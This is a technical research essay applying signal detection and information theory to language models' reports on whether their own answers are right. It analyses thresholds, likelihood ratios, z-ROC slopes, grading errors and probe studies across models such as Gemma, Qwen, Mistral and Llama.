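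The last case is a human participant in an experiment that Dayan (2023) reanalysed in *Metacognitive Information Theory*. People judged which way a briefly flashed striped pattern tilted, then rated their confidence. This participant was right on 855 of 998 trials overall, and on 415 of the 420 trials with ratings above 0.72, which Dayan counted as high confidence.

| | d' | c | Likelihood ratio, success | Likelihood ratio, failure |
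|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, trivia | 1.67 | −1.34 | 1.4 | 21 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, trivia | 1.63 | −0.83 | 1.9 | 9.9 |
| Models checking their reasoning | 1.37 | 0.01 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B, neutral sentence pairs | 0.53 | 0.15 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, conjectures | 0.83 | 0.55 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| Participant judging tilt | 1.78 | 0.92 | 14 | 1.9 |

The table shows how much of the difference between real cases the threshold can produce, but it is no evidence for the theory, because the larger ratio has to switch columns when c crosses zero. Gemma and Qwen are almost equally sensitive on trivia, but Gemma's "N" has twice the likelihood ratio of Qwen's. The participant's d' is close to Gemma's, but the pattern is nearly reversed. The participant's c of 0.92 reflects both a tendency to give low ratings and the cut-off of 0.72, which Dayan chose to get as much information as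 possible from two categories. The 14 also rests on only five confident mistakes.

A less sensitive model can have more informative failure reports. Gemini 3 Flash had a lower d' than Claude Sonnet 4.5 when saying whether it knew the answers to trivia questions. But Gemini rarely said "no", so its "no" had a likelihood ratio of about 4, compared with 2.9 for Claude's.

Training may move the threshold too. Cacioli found that the threshold for Llama-3-8B's token probabilities was −2.40 in the instruction-tuned version and −1.92 in the base version. The two versions were about equally sensitive, scoring 1.39 and 1.45 respectively on a version of d' that allows for unequal spreads. Cacioli later corrected the grading, which changed the scores to 1.35 and 1.47, a slightly wider gap.

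Research on eyewitnesses had the same problem. For decades, psychologists measured the accuracy of identifications by their likelihood ratio, which is the share of guilty suspects whom witnesses picked out divided by the share of innocent suspects picked out. Rotello and Chen (2016), in *ROC curve analyses of eyewitness identification decisions*, kept the area under the ROC curve constant and showed that the ratio rises as witnesses become more cautious, with the largest changes at the strictest thresholds. Identifications had a higher likelihood ratio when witnesses saw photographs one at a time instead of all together, even though the area under the curve was smaller. Rotello and Chen conclude that witnesses who saw the photographs one at a time were most likely just more cautious about picking anyone.

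### Changing the accuracy rate

The table shows how far Gemma's predictive values move with its accuracy if its likelihood ratios stay at 1.4 and 21.

| Share of answers right | Success reports that are true | Failure reports that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 99.5% |
| 50% | 59% | 95% |
| 75.5% | 81% | 87% |
| 95% | 96% | 52% |
| 99% | 99% | 17% |

The two predictive values are equal when accuracy is about 79%. Gemma's happen to be similar because its accuracy on these questions is close to that figure. If it got 99% of questions right, five out of six of its warnings would be false alarms. A user might reasonably decide that the warnings were useless, even though an answer with a warning would have a 17% chance of being wrong, compared with 1% for all answers.

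In practice, the ratios probably wouldn't stay the same, since harder questions may also produce more plausible mistakes.

### Information per report and information per question

A likelihood ratio measures how strong the evidence from a given report is, but it doesn't reflect how often such reports arrive. A very strong warning that almost never appears is of little help with most questions. Benish (2020), in *A Review of the Application of Information Theory to Clinical Diagnostic Testing*, distinguishes the information a particular test result provides from the information a doctor can expect before doing the test. Both quantities are in bits, so they can be compared directly.

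For a single report, the formula compares the chances of each outcome before and after the report:

$$\text{information from a report} = \sum_{\text{outcomes}} P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{report})\,\log_2 \frac{P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{report})}{P(\text{outcome})}$$

Before Gemma checks an answer, the chance that it is wrong is 24.5%. After an "N" it is 87%. The information from the "N" is therefore

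$$0.87\,\log_2\frac{0.87}{0.245} + 0.13\,\log_2\frac{0.13}{0.755} = 1.26 \text{ bits}$$

A "Y" raises the chance of a right answer only from 75.5% to 81% and provides 0.014 bits of information, about a ninetieth as much. The average information per question, with each figure weighted by how often its report occurs, is the mutual information between report and outcome.

| | c = −1.34 (actual) | c = 0 | c = +1.34 |
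|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers reported as failures | 9% | 35% | 76% |
| Bits from each failure report | 1.26 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| Bits from each success report | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| Average bits per question | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.09 |

At the neutral threshold (c = 0), neither report has a likelihood ratio above 4, but the average information per question is about 70% higher than at Gemma's actual threshold. Each report's contribution to that average is its frequency multiplied by its strength. Failure reports are rare and strong at the actual threshold, where they contribute 0.109 bits per question, and frequent and moderate at the neutral one, where they contribute 0.115. Success reports contribute 0.013 bits at the actual threshold and 0.092 at the neutral one. Gemma claims success so readily that its success reports carry almost no information, and this accounts for nearly all of the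 difference between the two thresholds.

Qwen's higher threshold has a similar effect. Its reports provide 0.20 bits per question, compared with Gemma's 0.12, even though its "N" has half the likelihood ratio of Gemma's. Qwen also gets fewer questions right, which leaves more uncertainty to remove, but this explains only a small part of the gap. At Qwen's accuracy of 58.5%, Gemma's hit and false-alarm rates would provide 0.14 bits.

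Unlike likelihood ratios, bits depend on the accuracy rate. A report with a ratio of 21 carries 1.26 bits if it predicts failure at Gemma's actual threshold, but only 0.32 if it predicts success at the mirrored threshold, because a right answer was already likely. If the model got half its questions right, the average information would be 0.14 bits at both c = −1.34 and c = +1.34, and twice that at c = 0.

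An informative report can also leave a reader less certain than before. At the neutral threshold, a failure report raises the chance of an error from 24.5% to 56%, which is close to even odds, so the reader's uncertainty rises from 0.80 to 0.99 bits. The report still provides 0.33 bits of information by correcting a mistaken presumption of success. Benish also points out that these measures leave out the value of the outcomes, so the threshold that yields the most bits may be the wrong one when some mistakes do more harm than others.

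### Trusting a warning and trusting its absence

Many systems would show a user only the warnings and leave the other answers unmarked. In research on alarms and other automation, compliance means acting on an alarm, and reliance means assuming all is well when no alarm sounds. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* (Drnec, Marathe and colleagues, 2016) reviews evidence that different errors affect the two behaviours. False alarms make people slower to act on an alarm because they verify it first, while missed hazards make them monitor the system more closely.

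Gemma's warnings are worth heeding, but the lack of a warning is only weak evidence that an answer is right. Out of 1,000 answers, about 245 are wrong. Gemma flags 75 of these, along with 11 right answers, and misses the other 170. An unflagged answer is therefore only slightly more likely to be right than one Gemma never checked.

A user who relies too much on such a model may not learn from experience to rely on it less. Someone who checks only the flagged answers will find that 87% of the warnings are justified and may come to think highly of the model's judgment, but will never see the 170 errors that the model failed to flag.

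When a model is cautious, its approval is strong evidence that an answer is right, but a lack of approval is only weak evidence that it is wrong. At c = +1.34, Gemma would approve about 235 of the 1,000 answers, and only four of those would be wrong, but it would withhold approval from more than 520 right ones. *VerifierBench* (2026) found similar caution in programs that 19 models wrote to check the work of AI agents. The programs judged other systems' work rather than the models' own, but the same arithmetic applies. Every model's programs rejected invalid solutions more reliably than they accepted valid ones. In one category of tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's programs accepted none of the solutions designed to fool them, but they also accepted only 23% of the valid ones. They were therefore only about 1.3 times as likely to reject a deceptive solution as a valid one.

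A model can score high on only one kind of answer because of its threshold alone. If it always replied "Correct", it would accept every right answer without any ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test of checking solutions to difficult mathematics problems, Claude Sonnet 4 overwhelmingly chose the label "Correct", so it accepted a high share of right answers whichever model had written them.

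### Comparing reports at mirrored thresholds

Researchers can test whether a model really recognizes its failures better than its successes by comparing failure reports at one threshold with success reports at the mirror-image threshold, so that both kinds of report are equally selective. If the difference disappears, the threshold caused it. If it remains, the distributions of evidence behind right and wrong answers must have different shapes, and the difference reflects the model's sensitivity.

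Gemma's failure reports flag 31% of its wrong answers and 1.5% of its right ones, a likelihood ratio of about 21. At the mirrored threshold, Gemma would accept 1.5% of its wrong answers, and the comparison depends on how many right answers it would accept. If it accepted 31% of them, success reports would have the same ratio, and Gemma would be no better at spotting failures than successes. If it accepted 20%, the ratio would be only about 13, and failure reports would be stronger evidence. If it accepted 45%, the ratio would be about 30, and success reports would be stronger evidence.

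This test needs a graded score, because a yes/no check has only one threshold. Sufficiently fine-grained confidence ratings would work, as would the difference between the probabilities that a model assigns to "Y" and "N". On an ROC plot, the test is whether the curve is symmetric about the diagonal from top left to bottom right. The area under the curve can't show this, because an asymmetric curve can have the same area as a symmetric one.

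Extreme thresholds also need a lot of data. Gemma gave 1,764 wrong answers, so a threshold that accepts 1.5% of them accepts only about 26. A success ratio based on so few errors would have a standard error of roughly a fifth of its value. Comparing several pairs of thresholds, including some nearer the middle, would make the result less dependent on a few answers.

Both sides of the comparison have to use the same set of answers, since c can change when the model's behaviour doesn't. It is measured from the midpoint between right and wrong answers, which shifts when the wrong answers get easier to spot. When Kumaran and colleagues replaced Gemma's own mistakes with wrong answers from another model, c rose from −1.14 to −0.78 for plausible substitutes and −0.33 for clearly wrong ones. They take this as evidence that Gemma's bias towards "Y" isn't fixed. But Gemma may have applied the same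 standard throughout, since the threshold was about two standard deviations below the average right answer in all three conditions.

Cacioli's token-probability data suggest that the spread of evidence is the same for right and wrong answers in only some models. On TriviaQA, the spread for wrong answers divided by the spread for right ones was 1.01 for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, but 0.78 for Mistral-7B-Instruct and 1.18 for Llama-3-8B-Base. If the spreads were always equal, every difference would vanish at mirrored thresholds and the test would be unnecessary.

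## Whether a difference remains when thresholds are matched

If the evidence for right and wrong answers follows bell curves, predictions of failure and success can differ in strength at mirrored thresholds only if the curves have different spreads.

Suppose a model's confidence varies more among its right answers than among its wrong ones. The wider spread puts more right answers at both ends of the confidence scale. Very high confidence is then especially strong evidence of success, because few wrong answers receive it. Very low confidence is weaker evidence of failure, because some right answers receive it too. If confidence varies more among wrong answers, very low confidence is more informative than very high confidence.

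### The slope of the z-ROC

Let the evidence for right answers have an average of μ_R and a standard deviation of σ_R, and let μ_W and σ_W be the same quantities for wrong answers. With the threshold at t,

$$z(\text{hit rate}) = \frac{\mu_R - t}{\sigma_R}, \qquad z(\text{false-alarm rate}) = \frac{\mu_W - t}{\sigma_W}$$

Solving the second equation for t and substituting it into the first gives a straight line:

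$$z(\text{hit rate}) = a + s\,z(\text{false-alarm rate}), \qquad a = \frac{\mu_R - \mu_W}{\sigma_R}, \qquad s = \frac{\sigma_W}{\sigma_R}$$

This line is the z-ROC. Its slope, s, is the spread of confidence on wrong answers divided by the spread on right ones. If the spreads are equal, s is 1 and a is d'.

With any other slope, d' depends on where the threshold happens to be. For example, take a line with a = 1.01 and s = 0.78. A strict threshold that accepts only 5% of wrong answers gives a d' of 1.37, and a lax one that flags only 5% of right answers gives 0.83, although the model's self-knowledge is the same. The usual replacement is d_a, which divides the distance between the two averages by a kind of average of the two spreads:

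$$d_a = \frac{\mu_R - \mu_W}{\sqrt{(\sigma_R^2 + \sigma_W^2)/2}} = a\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+s^2}}$$

In *Reject common measures like d′ and Corrected Recognition, embrace da*, Levi, Danino and colleagues (2026) tested d' and d_a on simulated memory experiments. Each experiment compared two conditions with the same sensitivity but different bias, so a sound measure should have found a significant difference only 5% of the time. When the simulated evidence followed bell curves of unequal spread, d' exceeded that rate and d_a did not. But d_a also failed when the evidence didn't follow bell curves.

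In studies of human memory, the slope averages about 0.8 but ranges from 0.5 to more than 1 between individuals, so Levi and colleagues estimate it separately for each person. *Stage 2 Registered Report* found a similar median slope, 0.86, in one experiment where people detected faint images. There is no obvious reason to expect one slope to fit all language models either.

### Matching the two reports

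To compare the two ends fairly, set one threshold so that 5% of wrong answers get a success report, and another so that 5% of right answers get a failure report. Since z(95%) is 1.645, the line gives

$$\text{right answers accepted} = \Phi(a - 1.645\,s), \qquad \text{wrong answers flagged} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{a - 1.645}{s}\right)$$

Dividing each share by 5% gives the likelihood ratios. Writing k for 1.645, or for the equivalent at any other false-report rate, the success ratio is larger exactly when

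$$(1 - s)\,[(1 + s)\,k - a] > 0$$

The term in square brackets is positive whenever the success threshold is above the failure threshold, which it must be if no answer is to receive both reports. Which report is stronger therefore depends only on the slope, s. Success reports are stronger if s is below 1, and failure reports are stronger if it is above 1.

Cacioli measured slopes for the token probabilities of four small open models. The table shows the results of applying the formulas to the TriviaQA values from the July 2026 version, with corrected grading. The last column gives the slopes for Natural Questions.

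| | s | d_a | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers flagged | Likelihood ratio, success | Likelihood ratio, failure | s, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.78 | 1.12 | 39% | 21% | 7.8 | 4.1 | 0.87 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.91 | 1.35 | 42% | 35% | 8.4 | 7.0 | 0.94 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 1.01 | 1.00 | 25% | 26% | 5.1 | 5.3 | 1.18 |
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 1.18 | 1.47 | 37% | 49% | 7.4 | 9.8 | 1.30 |

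For Mistral, a is 1.007, so the share of right answers accepted is Φ(1.007 − 0.779 × 1.645) = Φ(−0.275), or 39%. The share of wrong answers flagged is Φ((1.007 − 1.645)/0.779) = Φ(−0.819), or 21%.

A difference remains when thresholds are matched, but its direction depends on the model. Mistral's success reports are nearly twice as informative as its failure reports, while Llama-3-Base's failure reports are about a third more informative than its success reports. Gemma-2 is almost perfectly balanced on TriviaQA. On Natural Questions, all four slopes are higher, and the models keep the same order. Gemma-2's slope there is 1.18, so a single model's balance can change with the set of questions.

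These differences are small compared with the effect of the threshold. In the table, unequal spread makes a difference of at most a factor of two. Moving the threshold from one side of zero to the other swapped which of Gemma 3 27B's reports had a ratio of 21 and which had 1.4.

The factor depends on how strict the thresholds are. If each report may be false 20% of the time, Mistral's ratios are 3.2 for success and 2.9 for failure. At 1%, they would be 21 and 4.5, but these figures go well beyond the data. Cacioli divided the answers into eight groups of equal size, so the strictest measured threshold for failure flags the least confident eighth of answers. Mistral's 5% threshold flags about 12% of answers, which is roughly the limit of what was measured, while its 1% threshold would flag fewer than 3%.

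A single yes/no check cannot establish whether a model's failure reports are stronger than its success reports, because the comparison also depends on the slope. Gemma 3 27B's "N" has a ratio of about 21. At the mirrored threshold, its success reports would have the same ratio if the spreads were equal, a ratio of about 36 with Mistral's slope, and about 11 with Llama-3-Base's slope. Nobody has published Gemma 3 27B's slope for that check, so its failure reports could be either stronger or weaker than its success reports.

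It isn't clear why the slopes differ. Cacioli suggests that a model has learned some right answers very well and others barely, while its wrong answers cluster in between. This would produce a slope below 1, as in Mistral, but Llama-3-Base has a slope above 1. Llama-3-Instruct, the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3-Base, has a lower slope on both sets of questions, so tuning may widen the spread of confidence on right answers relative to wrong ones. But that is only one pair of models, and Gemma-2 has a slope above 1 even though it is also tuned.

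### Why earlier slopes pointed the other way

In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli had reported slopes between 0.52 and 0.84 for three of these models. Taken at face value, those slopes would mean that success reports are more informative than failure reports in all three, including Llama-3-Base. The two papers differ in how Cacioli grouped the confidence scores and how a program graded the answers. The table shows the effect of each difference separately, using the TriviaQA results at a temperature of 1.

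| | First paper, regression slope | First paper, fitted s | Second paper, old grades | Second paper, corrected grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 0.78 | 1.17 | 1.18 | 1.18 |

Most of the change in these slopes came from the grouping, since the corrected grades moved them by no more than 0.04. The first paper split the range of token probabilities into 20 bins of equal width. Some bins can end up with very few answers, but an ordinary regression line gives every bin the same weight. The first paper also fitted the two bell curves directly by maximum likelihood, which gives more weight to bins with more answers. The "fitted s" column shows the results of that fit.

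For Llama-3-Base, the two methods gave opposite asymmetries, with a slope of 0.78 favouring success reports and one of 1.17 favouring failure reports. Cacioli took the gap as a sign that the evidence didn't quite follow bell curves. But sparse bins were probably the main cause, because when the second paper used eight bins with equal numbers of items, the regression gave almost the same slopes as the earlier fit for both Llama models. Sparse bins had also distorted the fit for Mistral, whose d_a was between 1.68 and 2.15 with equal-width bins, depending on temperature, and between 1.45 and 1.59 with equal-count bins.

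The grades mattered more on Natural Questions, where correcting them raised Mistral's slope from 0.64 to 0.87.

### How grading errors create a false difference

A program that compares answers with a key often marks a right answer wrong because the wording is different. The answer and the model's report on it are then counted among the errors. The model reported success in most of these cases, so it seems to have been confidently wrong.

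Suppose a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right. It reports success on 80% of its right answers and failure on 80% of its wrong ones, so both likelihood ratios are 4. The grader never accepts a wrong answer but rejects 30% of the right ones, regardless of the model's confidence.

| | Correctly graded | As the program graded them |
|---|---|---|
| Right, success report | 480 | 336 |
| Right, failure report | 120 | 84 |
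| Wrong, success report | 80 | 224 |
| Wrong, failure report | 320 | 356 |
| Predictive value, success | 86% | 60% |
| Predictive value, failure | 73% | 81% |
| Likelihood ratio, success | 4.0 | 2.1 |
| Likelihood ratio, failure | 4.0 | 3.1 |

Predictive value makes failure reports look better than they are and success reports look much worse. Both likelihood ratios fall, but the success ratio falls further, creating a false difference between them. The model also appears to lean towards claiming success, although its threshold is exactly neutral.

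Matching the thresholds doesn't remove this error, and can make it worse. With bell curves that produce the rates in the example, both true ratios would be 10.3 if each report were false 5% of the time. The faulty grades would give a success ratio of 3.1 and a failure ratio of 7.4, because very few wrong answers have high confidence and the misgraded right answers outnumber them there. A grader that accepted wrong answers but never rejected right ones would instead make failure reports look worse.

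The counts can be corrected if the grader's miss rate is known. In the example, dividing the 336 accepted right answers by 0.7 gives the true count of 480. The model made 560 success reports in total, so the other 80 must be for wrong answers. Sherwin (2022), in *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications*, derives general formulas for medical tests whose reference standard makes both kinds of error. The simple version here works only if the grader misses the same share of right answers when the model is confident as when it is doubtful.

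A model's self-assessment can look better than it is when the grader makes the same mistakes as the model. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* (Foody, 2023) gives an example with 1,000 cases, 100 of them positive, and a classifier that is right on 80% of the positive cases and 80% of the negative ones. The true likelihood ratio of its positive reports is 4. When the classifier is measured against a reference standard that mislabels 10% of cases, the ratio appears to be 2.4 if the two sets of errors are unrelated and 8.6 if the classifier makes the same errors as the reference.

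Answer length can link errors in grading to errors in measured uncertainty. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, compared seven ways of grading answers and eight measures of uncertainty. Graders based on word overlap tend to mark long answers wrong, and some uncertainty measures rise with length, so the two agree for reasons unrelated to what the model knows. Under several of these graders, length alone was competitive with the uncertainty measures at predicting errors. When another language model judged the answers, length was the worst predictor. Language-model judges also agreed best with human raters on a sample of 450 answers. However, Santilli and colleagues warn that errors may again coincide if the same model judges the answers and supplies the confidence.

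### A correction that overturned a result

Both of Cacioli's papers originally relied on a program that accepted an answer if it matched a listed answer exactly or very nearly. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* reports a hand check of 1,200 answers, which found that the program had marked 30% of the correct ones wrong. Cacioli argued that these errors lowered measured sensitivity everywhere but did not invalidate comparisons, because the same questions produced the same wordy answers at every temperature.

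That reasoning does not apply to comparisons between models. The program tended to miss right answers that appeared inside longer sentences, and some models wrote much longer answers than others. It missed 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's. Cacioli added a rule that accepts an answer if it contains a listed answer word for word. Agreement with human graders rose from 0.76 to 0.86, and the new rule wrongly accepted 1.4% of answers.

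The correction raised Mistral's accuracy on TriviaQA from 43% to 56% and overturned the paper's main comparison. Under the old grades, Gemma-2 was the most accurate model and Mistral the least, and the ranking by accuracy was the exact reverse of the ranking by information ratio, which measures how informative a model's confidence is. Under the new grades, Mistral fell from first to third in information ratio, and the two rankings were no longer exact opposites.

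Mistral's results also show that the grading errors weren't random. Random errors pull AUROC2 towards 0.5, so removing them should have raised it. It rose slightly for the other three models but fell from 0.855 to 0.792 for Mistral. The program had apparently marked as wrong some right answers for which Mistral's confidence was relatively low, which made that confidence look like a better predictor of mistakes than it was. Long answers with low average token probability would explain this.

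The corrected program still makes grading errors. In a further check of 630 answers from seven models, 18% of those it rejected were right, and this rate varied between models by a factor of 2.4. Errors on this scale could account for the apparent advantage of Llama-3-Base's failure reports. Suppose a model had equal spreads and the same measured AUROC2 as Llama-3-Base, and 18% of its answers marked wrong were a random sample of its right ones. Its ratios at the 5% thresholds would appear to be about 5 for success and 11 for failure, a wider gap than the 7.4 and 9.8 measured for Llama-3-Base.

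The actual grading errors probably weren't random misses. Random misses would push the slopes up, so correcting them should have lowered the slopes, but six of the eight rose. The direction of any remaining distortion is therefore uncertain. The correction moved Mistral's slope on Natural Questions by more than the distance between Llama-3-Base's TriviaQA slope and 1, so slopes this close to 1 are weak evidence of a real difference. Mistral's 0.78 is further from 1, but the correction also changed the grades of Mistral's answers most.

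Grading errors can distort results even more for accurate models, because such models make few real mistakes. In *Screen Before You Interpret*, Cacioli (2026) asked 20 models, ranging from Gemma 3 1B to Claude Opus 4.6, to answer questions and then keep or withdraw each answer. On the free-text questions, the grading program counted 168 errors, but 83 of these were right answers in a different notation, such as "(1+√5)/2" where the key said "golden ratio". The models had kept 80 of the 83, and these were wrongly counted as unjustified claims of success. Cacioli excluded these questions from the main analysis.

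### Nearly empty cells

The four-model comparison used open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, run in compressed form on two sets of factual questions. It measured confidence only by token probability, so its slopes may not apply to what a model says about itself. *Screen Before You Interpret* found that, across 20 models, how well decisions to keep or withdraw answers tracked correctness was unrelated to how well stated confidence tracked it on a different test (rank correlation −0.07).

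The comparison is hard to repeat with stated confidence because the ratings cluster near the top of the scale. Among 33 models answering multiple-choice questions, the median model gave a confidence of at least 90 on 91% of the questions.

Accurate models pose a further problem, because one or more cells of the two-by-two table may be almost empty. The main analysis in *Screen Before You Interpret* used 452 questions with two possible answers each. Gemini 2.5 Pro withdrew three of its 30 wrong answers and none of its 422 right ones, so the likelihood ratio of its failure reports is 0.10 divided by zero, or infinity. Gemini 2.5 Flash withdrew three of its 22 wrong answers and one of its 430 right ones, which gives a ratio of 59. If Pro had withdrawn a single right answer, its ratio would have been 42, lower than Flash's.

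A common remedy is to add half a case to each cell. This would give Gemini 2.5 Pro a ratio of about 96, but that figure depends more on the added halves than on the model's behavior.

Sensitivity measures have the same weakness, because z(100%) is infinite. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), Claude Fable 5 recognized every AI-generated portrait. Its d' was 5.50 with the perfect rate capped just below 100%, and 3.41 with a correction to the underlying counts. The same correction lowered GPT-5.5's d' only from 2.49 to 2.42, because it had made enough mistakes. Identifying portraits is a type-1 task, but the arithmetic is the same when a model judges its own answers.

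When a model makes few errors, it can also be hard to tell whether its success reports carry any information. They carry none if the model keeps practically all its wrong answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 23 of its 24, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 80% to 99%. Cacioli treats success reports as uninformative only if the model keeps at least 95% of its wrong answers and the lower end of the interval is above 90%. Meeting this standard takes at least 35 errors if the model keeps every one, and 139 if it keeps 95% of them. Ten of the 20 models made fewer than 35 errors, too few to meet this standard. When Cacioli repeated the classification on random halves of the questions, only six models got the same verdict at least 90% of the time.

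Comparing the two kinds of prediction at matched thresholds requires even more errors. If the threshold lets a model predict success on only 5% of its wrong answers, a study needs 500 errors to observe 25 confident mistakes. A model that is right 99% of the time would have to answer 50,000 questions to make 500 errors.

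## Judging answers already given

A model can check a finished answer by marking it right or wrong, choosing to keep or withdraw it, or running tests on it. Whether the check catches errors depends largely on whether it uses evidence that did not shape the answer.

### Why an error is harder to detect than doubt

Suppose a model picks the answer with the most evidence behind it from k options, and its confidence comes from the same evidence and is calibrated. The chosen answer then has at least a 1/k chance of being right, because the model may be unsure of it but never rates another answer as more likely. Confidence is lowest, at 1/k, when every option looks equally likely and the model is guessing. Even then, a prediction that the answer is wrong can be right at most 1 − 1/k of the time, which is 50% with two options and 75% with four.

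This is a first-order account of confidence. Fleming and Daw (2017) modelled how people evaluate their own decisions and proposed a second-order account, in which confidence draws on another signal, partly independent of the one that drives the choice. Their account explains how people can press the wrong button and immediately know it.

To see how much a second signal helps, let the right answer be +1 or −1 with equal probability. One signal, x, determines the model's answer, and a second, y, arrives afterwards. Both follow bell curves centred on the right answer with a standard deviation of 1, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The model answers +1 if x is positive, which makes it right 84% of the time. Given both signals, the odds that +1 is right are

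$$e^{\,2(x+y)/(1+\rho)}$$

so the model should report failure when x + y has the opposite sign to x. If ρ is 1, y is a copy of x and this never happens. If ρ is 0, the model flags 67% of its wrong answers and 3% of its right ones, and 80% of its failure reports are true. If ρ is 0.5, it flags 41% of its wrong answers, and 68% of its failure reports are true. Both figures exceed the first-order ceiling of 50%.

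The ceiling is little help with trivia, where a question has so many possible answers that 1 − 1/k is close to 100%. Gemma 3 27B was right 87% of the time when it answered "N", but doubt alone could in principle do as well, so other evidence is needed to show a second signal.

### What Gemma's check draws on

Kumaran and colleagues looked for that evidence in Gemma's responses before and after the yes/no check. Gemma first answered each question without reasoning and chose one of ten confidence phrases. After the check, it received both its answer and the verdict, and answered the question again. Gemma always chose the most probable next token, so random sampling could not explain a changed answer.

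Stated confidence and token probability separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well, with AUROC2 scores of 0.74 and 0.76 respectively. They differed much more in how well they predicted Gemma's verdict. Token probability alone had an area under the curve of 0.67, and adding stated confidence raised it to 0.83. For wrong answers alone, token probability scored 0.48 and stated confidence 0.74.

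Kumaran and colleagues conclude that this rules out a first-order account. The finding does show that the verdict does not come from average token probability. But token probability is an imperfect measure of the evidence behind an answer, because a model may split its probability among several wordings of the same answer. A better measure might predict more of the verdicts.

Gemma's activations provide more direct evidence that its verdict on an answer was largely settled before the prompt asked for it. Kumaran and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, to predict the verdict from the line break after the answer. Activations there cannot reflect the later request to check the answer, because each position in the text can draw only on what comes before it. The probe scored 0.986, compared with 0.908 for the best combination of stated confidence, token probability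 and whether the answer was right. Among wrong answers, the probe scored 0.958 and the combination scored 0.715.

The probe predicted the model's verdict better than it predicted the truth, with a correlation of 0.91 between its score and the strength of the verdict but only 0.46 between its score and correctness. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, found that even probes meant to detect correctness may follow the verdict instead. Lu examined cases where four models with up to 14 billion parameters confidently endorsed a wrong answer or rejected a right one. The usual methods often scored the endorsed wrong answers above the rejected right ones. Reading a model's activations may therefore measure its verdict more precisely without making that verdict any more accurate.

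To test whether the signal at the line break affects the verdict, Kumaran and colleagues replaced the answer's representation with an average from other questions. This almost eliminated Gemma's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and d' fell from 1.17 to 0.09 on a set of 1,000 questions. They then restored the original activations at the line break alone, in one middle layer, and d' recovered to 0.89. Restoring the activations at slightly later positions had no effect, even though a probe could decode the verdict there too.

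The line break was sufficient but not necessary. Averaging out its activations alone changed almost nothing, because the last token of the answer carried the same information. In one middle layer, d' was 0.82 after disrupting that last token and 0.31 after disrupting both positions. The main results also held for Qwen 2.5 7B. Together, these experiments show that both models evaluate a completed answer using information that token probability doesn't capture, but they don't show how independent that information is of whatever produced the answer.

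The evaluation was also of limited use for correcting mistakes. Gemma changed nearly all the wrong answers it had marked N and 27% of those it had marked Y, but only about a third of the new answers in each group were right. Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. None of Gemma's outputs predicted which changes would succeed, and the probe did only slightly better than chance, at 0.61.

When Gemma judged wrong answers written by another model, its average confidence was 31% for plausible answers, 12% for clearly wrong ones and 6% for unrelated ones. It replaced 75%, 93% and 99% of them respectively, and more than 80% of the replacements were right. The probe also predicted successful changes much better here, at 0.81 to 0.86. However, Gemma had answered most of these questions correctly the first time, so the probe may mainly have identified questions that Gemma could already answer.

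### Agents that can run tests

A model with tools can get its second signal from outside. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied ten agents that complete tasks by typing commands into a computer. They found the first complete solution in each attempt, recreated the computer's state at that point, and ran the official tests on it. Other language models classified the result of the agent's own checks.

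The agents checked their work in more than 99% of attempts. When a check reported an error, the solution was wrong 93% of the time, but when it reported no error, the solution was right only 52% of the time. Much of this gap in favor of failure reports comes from the difficulty of the tasks, since the reported rates imply that about two thirds of first solutions were wrong. The checks caught 61% of wrong solutions and passed 90% of right ones, which gives likelihood ratios of about 6.3 for failure reports and 2.3 for success reports. If half the first solutions had been right, failure reports would have been correct about 86% of the time and success reports about 70%.

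The remaining difference is in the direction one would expect from the agents' threshold of about −0.5. Their d' was about 1.6, so they were far from perfect judges even after running tests. An agent usually writes its own tests, and if it has misunderstood the task, the tests can contain the same misunderstanding. Even after detecting an error, the agents repaired it only 49% of the time.

### Keeping or withdrawing an answer

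The keep-or-withdraw choices of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash come from a larger set of 524 test items in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026). Five tasks on learning, self-assessment, social reasoning, attention and executive function contain 452 of the items, and the rest belong to a task that starts before the model answers. After each answer, the 20 models tested also chose whether to bet that it was correct.

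Cacioli's main measure is the withdrawal difference, which is the share of wrong answers that a model withdraws minus the share of right answers that it withdraws. Eight models had an average difference of at least 15 percentage points, which Cacioli calls selective sensitivity. Five models, four Gemini models and Qwen 80B Think, showed blanket confidence, keeping at least 95% of their answers whether or not they were right. Only DeepSeek R1 showed blanket withdrawal, and the other six models fitted none of the three profiles consistently.

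The profiles are less distinct than their names suggest. Moving the cut-offs by five points reclassified nine or ten of the models, and most models changed profile between tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6's withdrawal difference ranged from 8 points on the learning task to 93 on executive function. Accuracy and withdrawal difference were practically unrelated (correlation 0.16), although Cacioli describes the two rankings as largely inverted.

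A follow-up, Cacioli's *Before You Interpret the Profile* (2026), gives enough rates for seven models to calculate their likelihood ratios.

| | Wrong answers withdrawn | Right answers withdrawn | d' | c | Likelihood ratio, success | Likelihood ratio, failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49% | 18% | 0.91 | −0.48 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| Qwen 80B Instruct | 22% | 5% | 0.90 | −1.23 | 1.2 | 4.6 |
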